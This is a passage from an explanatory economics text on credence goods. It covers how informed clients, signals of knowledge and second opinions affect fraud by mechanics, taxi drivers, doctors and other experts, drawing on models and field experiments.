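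Some large companies have improved their terms after public controversy, so users benefited without having to read anything. Ayres and Schwartz mention the first licence for Google's Chrome browser, which gave Google a permanent right to publish almost anything users sent through it. Apple at first required authors to sell any book made with its iBooks software through Apple.

These companies were famous, and a headline could summarise their terms. Less prominent terms can go unnoticed for a long time. The software company PC Pitstop hid an offer of a reward in its licence, and nobody claimed the $1,000 for four months. On April Fools' Day in 2010, the British retailer Gamestation added a clause giving it the right to claim customers' souls. More than 7,000 people bought something that day, and apparently none of them noticed the clause.

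Shoppers rarely learned about licences from reviews in 2007 either. Bakos and colleagues examined visits to 25 popular websites that might have discussed licences. In 148,552 browsing sessions, only three shoppers opened a page with information about one, and one of those pages was about a spoof licence. But a seller worried by a review could change the terms for everyone even if few shoppers read it, so this is better evidence about how shoppers learn than about how sellers behave.

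Sellers may also fear complaints after the sale. The persistent complainers Arbel and Shapira call nudniks judge a seller by its advertisements and by ordinary standards of fairness, whatever the contract permits. A seller may therefore write harsh terms and waive them when a customer makes a reasonable complaint. This helps people who complain more than people who don't. Arbel and Shapira also cite evidence that some contracts contain unenforceable terms, which can lead customers to give up when they read them after a dispute.

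### Whose interests the readers represent

Even if enough people read the contract, they may not want the same terms as everyone else. The law professor Clayton Gillette argued in 2004 that readers act as unappointed agents for non-readers. He thought courts should enforce standard contracts if the two groups' preferences match, but that this was the hardest condition to establish. A company's purchasing manager might insist on the right to install a program on fifty computers and not care about refunds, which may be a home user's main concern. Bakos and colleagues found that people who opened licences tended to be older and richer than other shoppers, which gives Gillette's worry some support.

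Ayres and Schwartz would give up on getting consumers to read whole contracts, even though Alan Schwartz was one of the two scholars who had brought the informed minority theory into law. They argue that people already know many terms from experience, friends and the purchases of others. A car buyer knows that the warranty will expire, but a mortgage borrower may not expect a penalty for early repayment. Ayres and Schwartz therefore think the law should concentrate on what they call term optimism, where a contract is worse than consumers expect.

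Under Ayres and Schwartz's proposal, companies would regularly survey customers about what they think their contract contains. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would be enforceable even in small print. A worse term would be enforceable only if it appeared in a warning box with a standard, government-designed border. Companies could not fill the box with expected terms and would have to list the unexpected ones in order of importance to consumers. When Ayres and Schwartz surveyed Facebook users about its terms, the users judged many correctly but were too optimistic about a few.

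A short box would reduce *k* from many minutes of reading to perhaps a few seconds for the terms where checking is most useful. But it would leave out a bad term that most people already expect. Ayres and Schwartz accept this because they care about whether consumers really consent, and they argue that consumers who expect a bad term will pay less for the product. But a customer who is more optimistic than the median customer gets no warning and may pay too much.

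## When the adviser can tell who is informed

A software company gives every buyer the same licence, so if one careful reader gets a clause removed, it disappears for everyone. A mechanic deals with his clients one at a time and can judge from their questions how much they know. He may answer honestly when a client asks about the gasket, but sell an unnecessary cooler to a client who asks what a gasket is.

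Suppose every client shows some sign of knowledge or ignorance, such as an accent or a technical term, and the sign is right with probability *q*. Informed clients look informed with that probability, and uninformed clients look uninformed with the same probability. Among the clients who look uninformed, the informed share is then

α(1 − *q*) / [α(1 − *q*) + (1 − α)*q*].

A mechanic who can see the sign compares this share, rather than α, with his threshold. Suppose he gains 2 from each uninformed client he misleads and loses 18 with each informed one, so his threshold is a tenth. Suppose also that 30 of his 100 clients are informed, which is three times the threshold.

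| How often the sign is right | Informed share among clients who look uninformed | Uninformed clients he misleads, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 15.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 9.7% | 56 |
| 90% | 4.5% | 63 |
| 100% | 0% | 70 |

The adviser starts misleading clients who look uninformed once *q* passes about 0.79. At *q* = 0.8, 62 clients look uninformed and only 6 of them are informed. If he misleads all 62, he gains 112 from the uninformed and loses 108 on the informed, for a net gain of 4. He stays honest with the other 38, including 14 who know nothing about cars but look informed.

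How good a sign he needs depends on how far the informed share exceeds the threshold. Honesty towards everyone survives as long as

*q* / (1 − *q*) ≤ α*L* / ((1 − α)*g*),

where the right-hand side is what he would lose by misleading everyone, divided by what he would gain. With 30 informed clients that ratio is 540/140. With 11 it is 198/178, and a sign that is right 53 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, ends the protection of everyone who looks uninformed.

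An imperfect sign of who is informed can also help uninformed clients when there are too few informed ones to protect them without it. If only 50 of 1,000 clients are informed, a mechanic who can't tell them apart misleads everybody. With a sign that is right 70 percent of the time, 320 clients look informed to him, and 35 of them are. That is just over a tenth, which is enough to keep him honest with all 320, including the 285 who are uninformed. With a perfect sign, he would mislead those 285.

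### Whom else an expert might cheat

Mechanics can see more about their clients than how much they know. Fong (2005), in *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?*, argues that experts who can see how their customers differ cheat selectively, as a substitute for charging them different prices. In Fong's theories, the targets include customers who value the repair highly and customers who cost a lot to serve. A garage with a posted price for each job cannot charge a courier more than anyone else for a gasket, even if the courier's van earns money every day it runs, but it can falsely tell the courier that the van needs a cooler.

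If that is right, an adviser can target a client for reasons unrelated to ignorance. Any comparison of informed and uninformed clients then has to control for how much they would pay.

Partial information may even make a client more likely to be cheated. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2011 model by Hyndman and Ozerturk in which some clients have a hint, not always correct, about whether their problem is minor or major, and the expert can see the hint. Among clients who value a repair highly, the expert most often cheats those whose hint suggests a major problem, because they half expect bad news and are readier to accept an expensive recommendation. The expert cheats clients with no hint less often, and those whose hint suggests a minor problem least often.

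Schneider and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory in 2016, and their experts cheated according to the hints they could see. The hints helped the experts and the low-risk clients but hurt the high-risk clients. Hiding the hints from the expert does not necessarily solve this. In a 2012 model by De Jaegher with hidden hints, a client with an unfavourable hint is still worse off when hints become more accurate. The reason is the same as for clients who decide whether to check. A client who is surer of having a major problem will keep accepting expensive treatment until the expert cheats more often.

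These clients have only a rough guess, which is far from enough to recognise bad advice. But much of what people know when they go to a garage or a doctor's surgery is probably of this kind.

### Taxi rides in Athens

Taxi rides are useful for studying targeting because a map shows the route an honest driver would have taken. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Athens in which five experimenters took 348 rides on 16 routes. They travelled in groups of three, with each member playing a different role. The first gave the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The second asked in Greek whether the driver knew the destination and said he didn't know the city. The third said the same thing in English.

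The roles separate knowledge of the route from knowledge of the fare. Taxi tariffs are the same all over Greece, so a Greek visitor to Athens may not know the way but probably knows the price per kilometre, while a foreigner probably knows neither.

Drivers cheated on whatever the passenger seemed not to know. Their detours were about twice as long for both kinds of visitor as for apparent locals. False charges depended on the passenger's language. Drivers overcharged 22 percent of the English speakers and 6 percent of the others, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer.

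An earlier version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) covers 174 rides. The experimenters carried hidden satellite loggers that recorded the route second by second. Locals travelled 5 percent further than the shortest possible route, while Greek visitors and foreigners both travelled 10 percent further. The detours saved no time, since the visitors' rides lasted slightly longer on average. In the 19 cases of overcharging, drivers mostly invented surcharges or used the night tariff during the day, and the excess averaged €4.30, about a third of a typical fare. On average, locals paid 4 percent more than the cheapest ride in each group of three, Greek visitors 9 percent more and foreigners 19 percent more.

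Because the experimenters swapped roles, differences in their real knowledge, taste or bargaining skill cannot explain these results. Balafoutas and colleagues also consider whether drivers thought locals were more likely to report them or ride with them again, or simply preferred their own townspeople. Under each explanation, Greek visitors should fare worse than locals and better than foreigners on both kinds of fraud. Instead, they fared as badly as foreigners on detours and about as well as locals on charges, although the comparison on charges rests on few cases. No driver offered a business card, as one hoping for repeat business might.

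The two kinds of fraud also differ in how much a driver risks, since being recognised as a cheat harms him less when the passenger can't prove it. A driver who takes a detour can always say he was avoiding traffic, but one who charges the night tariff at noon has no such excuse. Of the 174 rides, 45 percent included a detour that added at least 5 percent to the shortest route, while only 11 percent involved a false charge.

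Drivers were more honest with passengers who spoke Greek and simply didn't admit to being unfamiliar with Athens, even though these passengers showed no knowledge of the city. Greek visitors can do the same, but visitors with a foreign accent can't. Even so, nearly four in five foreigners paid the correct fare. Locals may have contributed by making honest driving a habit, or the reason may be fines, licensing rules and ordinary decency. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it compared passengers with each other and didn't include a city without locals.

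### Telling the seller what you know

In Athens the passengers revealed ignorance. Several other experiments had clients reveal knowledge, with mixed results.

Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017), in *Repairing the Damage*, had callers ask car repair shops for price quotes in a large field experiment. Some callers seemed to know the market price, some seemed to have no idea, and some cited a wrong price. The shops adjusted their first quote to what the caller seemed to know. Callers who mentioned a higher price got a higher quote, so callers who overestimate the price raise their own quote by mentioning it.

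The shops quoted women higher prices than men when callers seemed uninformed, but not when callers mentioned a price. Since the men seemed just as uninformed as the women, the shops cannot have been using a caller's sex only to guess who was informed. They may have been using it to guess how much an uninformed caller would accept, which was unnecessary once the caller mentioned a price. The shops were also more willing to lower a quote when a woman asked than when a man did, which doesn't fit a simple explanation that women are weaker bargainers.

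A phone call for a quote tests for price discrimination rather than bad advice, because the caller names the repair and the shop only prices it. Such calls do show how readily sellers adjust to the caller. Since each caller gets a separate quote, a caller who knows the price has no obvious way to lower the next caller's quote.

Computer repair comes closer to the case of the leaking cooler. In a 2019 paper that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, Kerschbamer and colleagues sent secret shoppers to German repair shops to test whether customers benefit from looking up a fault online first. Some shoppers offered no diagnosis, some offered a correct one and some a false one. A correct diagnosis didn't affect the price, but a false one doubled it. Because online diagnoses are unreliable and customers can't tell which are right, Kerschbamer and colleagues advise customers who aren't certain of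 a diagnosis not to mention it.

One possible reason a correct diagnosis brought no benefit is that it did not help the customer check the bill. In an earlier experiment with Austrian computer shops, most of the fraud was charging for hours nobody had worked, and a customer can know which part has failed without knowing how long it took to replace. When a customer gives a false diagnosis, however, the shop learns that they can't recognise the real fault and may already expect to pay to fix a different one.

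Where shoppers did benefit from seeming knowledgeable, the benefit again went only to them. In India, Anagol and colleagues sent people to ask agents about life insurance. Agents recommended suitable products as little as 5 percent of the time, preferring ones that paid them more commission, but gave better advice to customers who appeared to understand the products.

In a 2011 study of Chinese doctors, Currie, Lin and Zhang sent two patients to each doctor and had one of them show some knowledge of antibiotics. The doctors were less likely to prescribe antibiotics to that patient. Because both patients saw the same doctor, the difference can't be due to knowledgeable people choosing better doctors. The study also shows targeting directly, since the same doctor prescribed differently depending on whether the patient seemed informed.

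Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that the patient showed some knowledge of antibiotics in general, while the knowledge that matters for a credence good is whether this patient needs them. It is also hard to rule out that doctors were responding to what they thought the patient wanted. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics because he thinks patients expect them may take an informed remark as a polite request not to have any, and change his prescription even if he had never meant to exploit anyone.

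### Doctors as patients

Actors can only pretend to be experts. Records of real patients include real experts, but they differ from other patients in ways besides their knowledge.

Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared mothers who were physicians with other highly educated mothers, using hospital records from California and Texas, which together account for almost a quarter of American births. When insurers pay a fee for each service, an obstetrician typically earns a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean section than for a vaginal delivery, and usually spends less time on it. The physician mothers were 7 to 9 percent less likely to have a caesarean. Since about a third of all births in the two states are caesareans, the gap is roughly two or three births in a hundred. The physician mothers and their babies also had fewer health problems afterwards.

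The whole gap comes from operations that follow an attempt at labour, when guidelines are often vague and a patient can hardly go elsewhere for a second opinion. Johnson and Rehavi model the obstetrician's decision in much the same way as the mechanic's. Some patients can judge whether they need the operation. The obstetrician doesn't know which, so she uses what she can see to estimate each patient's chance of being informed. An informed patient will refuse a needless operation and think less of the doctor who suggested it, so the obstetrician recommends fewer needless operations to patients who seem likely to be informed.

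In that model, informed patients have fewer needless operations both because obstetricians target needless recommendations at other patients and because informed patients turn such recommendations down. Even if obstetricians recommended the operation equally to all mothers, mothers who were physicians would refuse needless operations that others would accept, and the records would still show a gap. Refusals could not create a gap in the Athens experiment because the experimenters left the choice of route to the driver.

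The gap could also arise because physicians choose better hospitals, dislike surgery more, value their time differently or are more likely to sue. Johnson and Rehavi estimate that the choice of hospital or doctor explains only about a fifth of it. To test the other explanations, they use a group of Californian hospitals owned by an insurer, where 15 percent of the state's births take place. The insurer bears the cost of every operation and pays nearly all its doctors a salary, so nobody there earns more from a caesarean. Mothers who were not physicians had caesareans more often in hospitals that profited from them than in the insurer's hospitals, while physicians had them about equally often in both.

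That result is evidence against explanations based on taste, since a physician who disliked surgery would avoid it in either kind of hospital. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on standing or bargaining skill. An obstetrician may hesitate out of courtesy to push a needless operation on a colleague, and that courtesy would make a difference only where she had a reason to push one. Johnson and Rehavi also found that caesareans were rarest among physicians in the most relevant specialties. Knowledge would explain this well, but an obstetrician is also most likely to regard those physicians as colleagues.

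Other mothers do not seem to have shared any protection the physicians had, because their treatment still varied with the hospital's incentives. The model of targeting would predict this result, since physicians are a tiny fraction of all mothers and their occupation is easy to discover. The comparison cannot show whether a larger group of informed mothers who were harder to identify would have protected the rest.

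In 2008, the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson similarly compared houses that estate agents sold for themselves with houses they sold for clients. The agents left their own houses on the market for longer and got better prices. An agent who earns 1.5 percent of the sale price gains only 150 by waiting for an offer that is 10,000 higher, whereas the owner gains nearly all of it. When an agent sells her own house, there is no uninformed client and no conflict of interest. The comparison therefore measures the agency loss well, but it doesn't show how an agent would treat a client who knew as much as she did, and her clients gain nothing when she waits for a better price on her own house.

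### Wealth and who pays

Knowledgeable clients are often richer than others, so sellers might be responding to wealth rather than knowledge. The evidence is mixed. In the Swiss study where a patient with healthy teeth visited 180 dentists, the dentists recommended needless treatment more often when the patient appeared to be of low social status. In Athens, half the passengers wore suits and carried briefcases, while the rest dressed casually and carried backpacks. In the first 174 rides, drivers seemed to take passengers in suits on slightly longer detours, but from the full sample Balafoutas and colleagues concluded that apparent income seemed to have no effect on fraud.

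The passengers in suits did not do well, so looking rich does not earn people better treatment everywhere. The dentists' behavior is harder to interpret, because a well-dressed patient may seem better educated or better connected, as well as richer. If so, dentists who respond to status are using it to judge how much a patient knows, as the mechanic does with an accent.

German data on financial advice are similarly ambiguous. Bucher-Koenen and Koenen found in 2015 that women and people without higher education, who appear to advisers to know less about finance, received worse advice. Their explanation is that informed clients can find better alternatives on their own, so the adviser must offer them something good to keep their business. That is plausible, but the data came from a survey rather than an experiment, and people with degrees may also have more to invest, which would make an adviser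 keener to keep them.

Who pays the bill also matters. In another Athens experiment, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some taxi passengers mention that their employer would reimburse the fare. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* reports that these passengers were about 13 percent more likely to pay more than the ride justified. The remark made them sound less likely to care about the fare, not less familiar with Athens. An informed client disciplines an adviser by objecting or leaving, but one who is spending somebody else's money may do neither, so a driver deciding whom to cheat can treat such a passenger as uninformed.

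### Whether anyone else benefits

All the field experiments above changed how one client appeared without changing the adviser's other clients. Picking up one more passenger who seems to know the way gives a driver no reason to change his view of passengers in general. These experiments can therefore detect targeting, but they would miss discipline even if it were strong. To detect discipline, a researcher would have to compare advisers who face different shares of informed clients and record how each treats the uninformed.

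The Athens data allow a weak version of such a comparison. The routes covered rich and poor districts as well as tourist spots, so the mix of passengers presumably differed between starting points. In the 174-ride sample, Balafoutas and colleagues found no detectable effect of the route on fraud after controlling for the roles the passengers played. With about a dozen rides per route, only a large effect would have shown up. Taxis also move around, so a driver who has just left a tourist district may next pick someone up in a suburb. A proper test would need many more rides and some way to stop dishonest drivers from choosing the ranks where tourists wait.

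Targeting also depends on clients revealing whether they are informed. Balafoutas (2013), in *Don't get taken for a ride*, advises people to avoid seeming clueless, for example by mentioning an imaginary doctor in the family or by asking the mechanic to leave the old parts in the boot. Bluffs like the imaginary doctor work only while enough of the people who claim to be informed really are. With a threshold of a tenth and 5 informed clients in 100, up to 45 others can pretend to be informed before the adviser stops believing any of them. With 30 informed clients, all 70 of the others can pretend, because the adviser then treats everyone alike, and 30 percent is enough to keep him honest. Evidence from the computer shops suggests keeping the bluff vague, since a specific wrong guess cost customers more than saying nothing.

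Asking for the old parts is better than bluffing because it lets the client check something, as does following the route on a phone, which Balafoutas also recommends. Many conference organisers email their guests the expected fare from the airport, and a foreigner who has read the email knows the fare as well as a local does. The driver can then infer less from a foreign accent about who will notice a false charge. If enough visitors know the fare, and drivers can't tell which ones, the visitors who check may protect those who never opened the email.

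## Second opinions in theory

A foreign visitor who has read an email about taxi fares can check the driver because somebody else supplied the knowledge. A car owner can get similar help by taking her car to a second mechanic before she agrees to a repair, and she doesn't have to understand either diagnosis. If one mechanic recommends a new cooler and the other offers to fix the leak with a gasket, at least one of them is wrong. As long as the second mechanic has to fix the leak as he offered, she can choose the cheaper repair without finding out who lied. It is harder to use one adviser against another when they only give advice without promising anything.

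### Comparing two estimates

Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, analysed a market where clients can protect themselves by getting second opinions. The mechanic must fix the car, but the client can't see the work, so he can fit a gasket and bill her for a cooler. He sees the fault but doesn't know whether she has already been to another mechanic.

Liu and Moriya (2025) explain in *Search in Credence Goods Markets* that complete honesty is impossible in this market if a second opinion costs anything. As with a paid test, nobody would pay to check a mechanic who was always honest. A second opinion has the further weakness that the second mechanic has the same reason to lie as the first.

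Fixing the prices makes it easier to see what happens instead. Suppose half of all leaks come from a broken cooler, the bill is 6 for a gasket and 10 for a cooler, and clients need their cars too much to leave them broken. Mechanics call a worn gasket a broken cooler a fraction *m* of the time. A client who hears "gasket" accepts. If she hears "cooler", the chance that she only has a worn gasket is *m*/(1 + *m*). A second mechanic would then admit it with probability 1 − *m*, which would save her 4. On average, a second opinion is therefore worth

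4*m*(1 − *m*) / (1 + *m*).

The value of a second opinion is zero if mechanics never lie. It is also zero if they always lie, because the second mechanic would repeat what the first said. It peaks at about 0.69, when they lie 41 percent of the time. If a second opinion costs more than that, nobody seeks one and mechanics bill everyone for a cooler.

If a second opinion costs 0.6, clients are indifferent between accepting and asking again when mechanics lie either 25 or 60 percent of the time. The mechanic must also be indifferent between lying and honesty. He earns 4 on a gasket billed honestly and 8 on one billed as a cooler, so he is indifferent when lying halves his chance of a sale. If mechanics lie 25 percent of the time, this happens when 57 percent of clients whose first mechanic says "cooler" go to a second. If they lie 60 percent of the time, it happens when 71 percent do.

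Halving the cost of a second opinion to 0.3 reduces the lower rate of lying to 9 percent but raises the higher one to 84 percent. Mechanics may also lie all the time, since a client who expects that has no reason to get a second opinion. Cheaper second opinions therefore help clients whose mechanics are already fairly honest, but may not help the rest. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* that Wolinsky had already seen that cheaper search could either increase or reduce cheating.

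### Specialists, estimates and reputation

Mechanics may escape this by specialising. A workshop that publicly commits to fitting only gaskets gains nothing by claiming that a cooler is broken, because it would have to send the client away. The cooler workshop sees only clients the gasket workshop has turned away, so it cannot profit from lying either. As before, the drawback is the second diagnosis.

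Specialisation depends on the public commitment. If the gasket workshop secretly kept a few coolers, it would have the same temptation as any other mechanic. Cao and colleagues rule out such commitments in their own model, arguing that many experts can't make them or find it cheaper to treat a range of problems.

In a 1991 working paper with the same title as Wolinsky's article, the cost of searching also affects how the whole trade does business. If getting a diagnosis is cheap and diagnoses are accurate, experts tend to give binding estimates in advance, and clients compare them. Otherwise, clients tend to get the bill after the work is done and have to rely on the expert's reputation to keep him honest.

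A roofer can often give an estimate after a ten-minute inspection, so getting three estimates is easy. A mechanic may have to take a gearbox apart to find the fault, and few owners will pay a second mechanic to do it again. Clients therefore depend most on reputation when faults are hard to find, but these are also the faults they are least able to describe accurately to other clients.

### When a careful diagnosis takes effort

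Second opinions, like informed clients, discipline a mechanic only if his profit margin is large enough that he wants to keep the customer. In Wolinsky's *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods* (1994), mechanics keep some of that margin even under intense competition, and the cheaper services sell for more than they cost to provide.

Competition does more damage if the mechanic has to work to find the fault. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) assumes that a proper diagnosis takes effort that the client can't see. Experts compete by offering contracts, and clients can collect several opinions. The mechanic's failure to look for the fault is a bigger danger here than his lying about what he found.

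A much simpler example than the paper's shows the conflict. Suppose a careful diagnosis takes time that the mechanic values at 1. Some clients get a second opinion and buy from him only if it agrees with his, which it always does if he was careful and never does if he guessed. Guessing saves him 1 per client but loses him the sale to each client who checks. If the price of the job exceeds the cost of the repair by 4, he has no reason to guess as long as at least a quarter of clients check. If the margin is 2, at least half must check, and if it is 1, all of them must.

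Each mechanic still has a reason to cut his price. Clients can see prices but not effort, and a client with two matching diagnoses prefers the cheaper mechanic. A mechanic who cuts his price can therefore win clients whom a rival has carefully diagnosed, and the rival earns nothing for that effort. As margins shrink, guessing becomes more tempting and preventing it takes more checking.

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky conclude that the market falls short of the second best, which is the most people could achieve while effort stays hidden. No market with hidden effort should be expected to reach the first best, which is what people could achieve if effort were visible. But because this market misses the second best too, a regulator who knows no more than the clients could still improve matters, and Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that price control does so by limiting price competition. In a 1998 working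 paper on the same problem, they report that the market misses the second best under every type of contract they study, and that in some cases people gain nothing from trading.

In the simple example, a minimum price that raised the margin from 2 to 4 would reduce the number of clients who need to check from 50 in a hundred to 25. If each check costs a client 2, this saves 50, but the hundred clients pay the mechanics an extra 200. Total welfare rises because the 200 is a transfer from clients to mechanics, but the clients as a group are worse off by 150. A regulator who cared only about clients would therefore need a reason other than total welfare to set a minimum price.

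There may be other remedies. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, also assume hidden effort, but let the payment depend on the client's own judgement of whether the treatment worked. They show that the first best is always attainable if one expert can diagnose and another can treat, and that it is also attainable if both sides care as much about later payoffs as about immediate ones.

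### Clients who shop around for free

The clients in Wolinsky's market are all alike, and each decides whether another opinion is worth its cost. Cao and colleagues start from Dale Stahl's model of prices, add experts who know what each client needs, and let clients differ in what they pay for visits. Some clients, called shoppers, visit every expert at no cost, perhaps through a website that collects quotes. The others pay for each visit after the first.

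Shoppers are an unusual informed minority because they can't judge a diagnosis any better than other clients can. Their only extra information is what other experts offered. Experts can't tell shoppers from other clients, so they treat everyone the same way. An expert may win the shoppers by recommending a minor repair at a low price. Recommending a major repair at a high price will probably lose them, but it earns him more from clients who stop at the first expert they visit.

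Clients in this model can see which repair they get, so an expert who exaggerates a problem has to carry out the unnecessary work. Take two experts, and suppose that half of all problems are major. Solving a minor problem is worth 10 to the client and costs the expert nothing. Solving a major one is worth 30 and costs 1. An extra visit costs 3.5 for anyone who isn't a shopper. Solving the model for different shares of shoppers gives these results:

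| Share of shoppers | How often experts call a minor problem major | Average price others pay when the problem is minor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 16.0 |
| 25% | 63% | 11.5 |
| 30% | 12% | 8.1 |
| 40% | 0% | 6.1 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.3 |

Clients sometimes pay more than 10 to fix a minor problem because they think it may be a major one. Once about 38 percent of clients are shoppers, the expert expects the same profit from either repair, so he has no reason to exaggerate and becomes completely honest. Prices keep falling as the share of shoppers rises further. Competition for shoppers now produces the equal mark-ups required by the old rule.

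The share of shoppers needed depends on how much an extra visit costs everyone else. If it cost 0.9 instead of 3.5, a tenth would be enough. Some shoppers are always needed, because if every client has to pay even a little for an extra visit, experts charge as much as clients will pay, and complete honesty is impossible.

More shoppers can also lead experts to exaggerate more. Suppose a major repair costs the expert 30 and is worth 150, and an extra visit costs 12. In one equilibrium, experts exaggerate 46 percent of minor problems when 30 percent of clients are shoppers, and 66 percent when 40 percent are. An honest expert attracts shoppers by undercutting other honest experts. When exaggeration is below a critical level, which depends on the costs and the number of experts, extra shoppers intensify this price competition so much that honesty becomes less profitable than lying. In this example,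 the critical level is so high that extra shoppers always have this effect.

Adding experts can also increase exaggeration. In the market shown in the table, with 30 percent shoppers, two experts exaggerate 12 percent of minor problems, while five exaggerate 72 percent. An honest expert with four rivals is seldom the cheapest, so being honest wins it fewer shoppers. When major repairs are expensive, however, Cao and colleagues find that adding experts reduces exaggeration.

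One of their results is useful to clients who can't shop around. An expert who exaggerates has little chance of winning shoppers, so he charges a high price to the clients he can keep. If an expert recommends a major repair at an unusually low price, the client can believe him.

All of this requires that clients can see which repair they got. If they can't, the expert can do the minor repair and charge for the major one, as in Wolinsky's market. Cao and colleagues find that experts are then no longer completely honest, even when search costs are low.

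### Clients who are looking for something else

Liu and Moriya found another way to keep experts honest, which works even when no client can shop around for free and clients can't see the repair. Their clients visit several experts to find one who suits them, such as a doctor who explains things or a mechanic close to home. In the process, some clients discover that an expert has lied.

Suppose a client's fit with a mechanic is worth between 0 and 2 to her, with every value equally likely, and each visit costs 0.16. A client who expects honesty keeps looking until she finds a fit worth at least 1.2, so 60 percent of clients leave the first mechanic they try. If a mechanic tells a client with a worn gasket that her cooler is broken, he makes the sale only if she hasn't already been elsewhere and likes him enough to stay. He therefore loses 60 percent of the sales he would have made honestly.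 With bills of 6 and 10, he earns 8 instead of 4 on each remaining sale, but 40 percent of 8 is only 3.2, so he earns more by being honest.

The share of clients who keep looking replaces the informed share. The mechanic gains *g* = 4 from a successful lie and loses *L* = 4 from a failed one, so the threshold is *g*/(*g* + *L*), or one half, and 60 percent is enough to deter lying. The argument assumes that no client would pay 4 extra for a mechanic who suits them better.

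Better matching can undo this. Suppose a website lists only mechanics whose fit is worth at least 1 to the client. Clients are then more easily satisfied, and only 43 percent leave the first mechanic, which is below the threshold, so the mechanics start lying. In a market with many mechanics, the website saves each client about 0.23 through better fits and fewer visits. But if mechanics now bill every client for a cooler, the half with worn gaskets each pay 4 more, an average of 2 per client.

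Liu and Moriya prove that removing the worst matches has this effect on honesty whenever good fits are at least as common as poor ones. Otherwise honesty can rise or fall, because clients with better options also become choosier.

Price competition threatens honesty here too. If many mechanics set their own prices in the original example, competition reduces the margin on an honest repair to 0.8. A mechanic who charges the going rate for a cooler but fits a gasket makes 4.8, so he will lie even though he loses 60 percent of his sales. Liu and Moriya show that experts can stay honest under price competition if there are many of them, search costs are low and exceptionally good fits are rare. In the example, such fits are too common, and a lower search cost would not keep mechanics honest.

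### A cheap repair as bait

Wolinsky, Cao and colleagues, and Liu and Moriya assume that the expert must solve the problem. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, some experts are always honest and the rest are opportunists. If a treatment fails, the client can go back to the same expert or pay more to find a new one.

An opportunist may then recommend too little. Suppose the mechanic earns 2 on a gasket and 5 on a cooler. When the cooler is broken, he can say so and earn 5 if the client believes him. Or he can fit a gasket, which she accepts more readily because it is cheap, and wait for the leak to return. If she comes back, he also sells her the cooler and earns 7 in total.

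By then she knows that the cooler is broken and, since experts in the basic model never misdiagnose, that he misled her. She still goes back to him because she needs a new cooler, every mechanic charges the same for one, and finding somebody else would be more trouble. The trick depends on that difference in trouble, so it would fail with a client angry enough to prefer a stranger.

The same opportunist may also sell coolers to people with worn gaskets, so both kinds of fraud can occur together. Xu and colleagues find that a larger share of honest experts can leave clients worse off, because clients become more willing to accept what they are told, which gives the remaining opportunists more reason to cheat.

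They also find that clients may do better if experts can see the diagnoses they received earlier. This conflicts with the usual assumption in these models that an expert is cautious partly because he doesn't know whether a client has already had another opinion. A mechanic who could see that a client had come straight to him would know that she had no earlier diagnosis to contradict his. So whether clients should share their records depends on which kind of fraud they should worry about more, and they usually won't know that.

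### When honest mechanics disagree

Two mechanics may also disagree because one of them made a mistake. In *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, Baumann and Rasch (2023) study clients who can seek a second opinion when diagnoses may be wrong. They point out that people often recommend second opinions as a cure for fraud, but an honest expert may also give bad advice after misreading the problem.

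Mistakes can reduce lying in Wolinsky's market. With the fixed prices of 6 and 10 and a second opinion that costs 0.6, one possible outcome without mistakes was that mechanics lied about 25 percent of worn gaskets. The outcome changes if even an honest mechanic mistakes 10 percent of worn gaskets for broken coolers, and different mechanics make their mistakes independently. A client deciding whether to ask again cares only about the chance that a diagnosis of "cooler" is wrong. The total share of worn gaskets diagnosed as broken coolers, through lies or mistakes, therefore stays at 25 percent, and mechanics lie about only 15 percent.

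If mistakes rise to 30 percent, clients have reason to seek a second opinion even when nobody lies, just as they do when they are searching for a better fit. Enough of them do so to make lying unprofitable, and all the mechanics can be honest. But clients now get the wrong recommendation for 30 percent of worn gaskets, more than when some mechanics were lying.

Mistakes also make it harder to punish a liar. If a second mechanic contradicts the first one's diagnosis, the first can say that he misread the gauge, and clients who post a bad review after every disagreement will hurt honest mechanics too.

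Searching for second opinions has another drawback. Wolinsky found that when experts can misdiagnose, clients who search tend to push prices up for everyone. This might happen, for example, when estimates are binding. A mechanic who mistakes a broken cooler for a worn gasket gives too low an estimate and has to honour it, and a client who collects several estimates will choose that one. The more estimates clients collect, the more often a job goes to a mechanic who underestimated it, so mechanics have to charge more on every job to cover their losses on those.

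## Second opinions in experiments, clinics and repair shops

In Wolinsky's market, cheaper second opinions could make mechanics either more or less honest. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, set up a similar market in a laboratory, where doctors could sell patients a more expensive treatment than they needed. Overtreatment fell significantly when patients could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions became cheaper, patients asked for more of them, but doctors did not become more honest. The savings on needless treatment exceeded the cost of the extra visits only when second opinions were cheap.

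The doctors were also more honest than theory predicts. In one version of the experiment, they knew whether a patient had already seen another doctor. Patients in such models buy from the last doctor they visit, so a selfish doctor who knows he is second should overtreat everyone with a minor problem. Doctors who knew they were second did so 58 percent of the time, according to the reanalysis in *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns* (Colombo and Ursino, 2020). Doctors who didn't know their place in the order overtreated 53 percent of the time. Fear of a later opinion seems to explain only a small part of the doctors' honesty.

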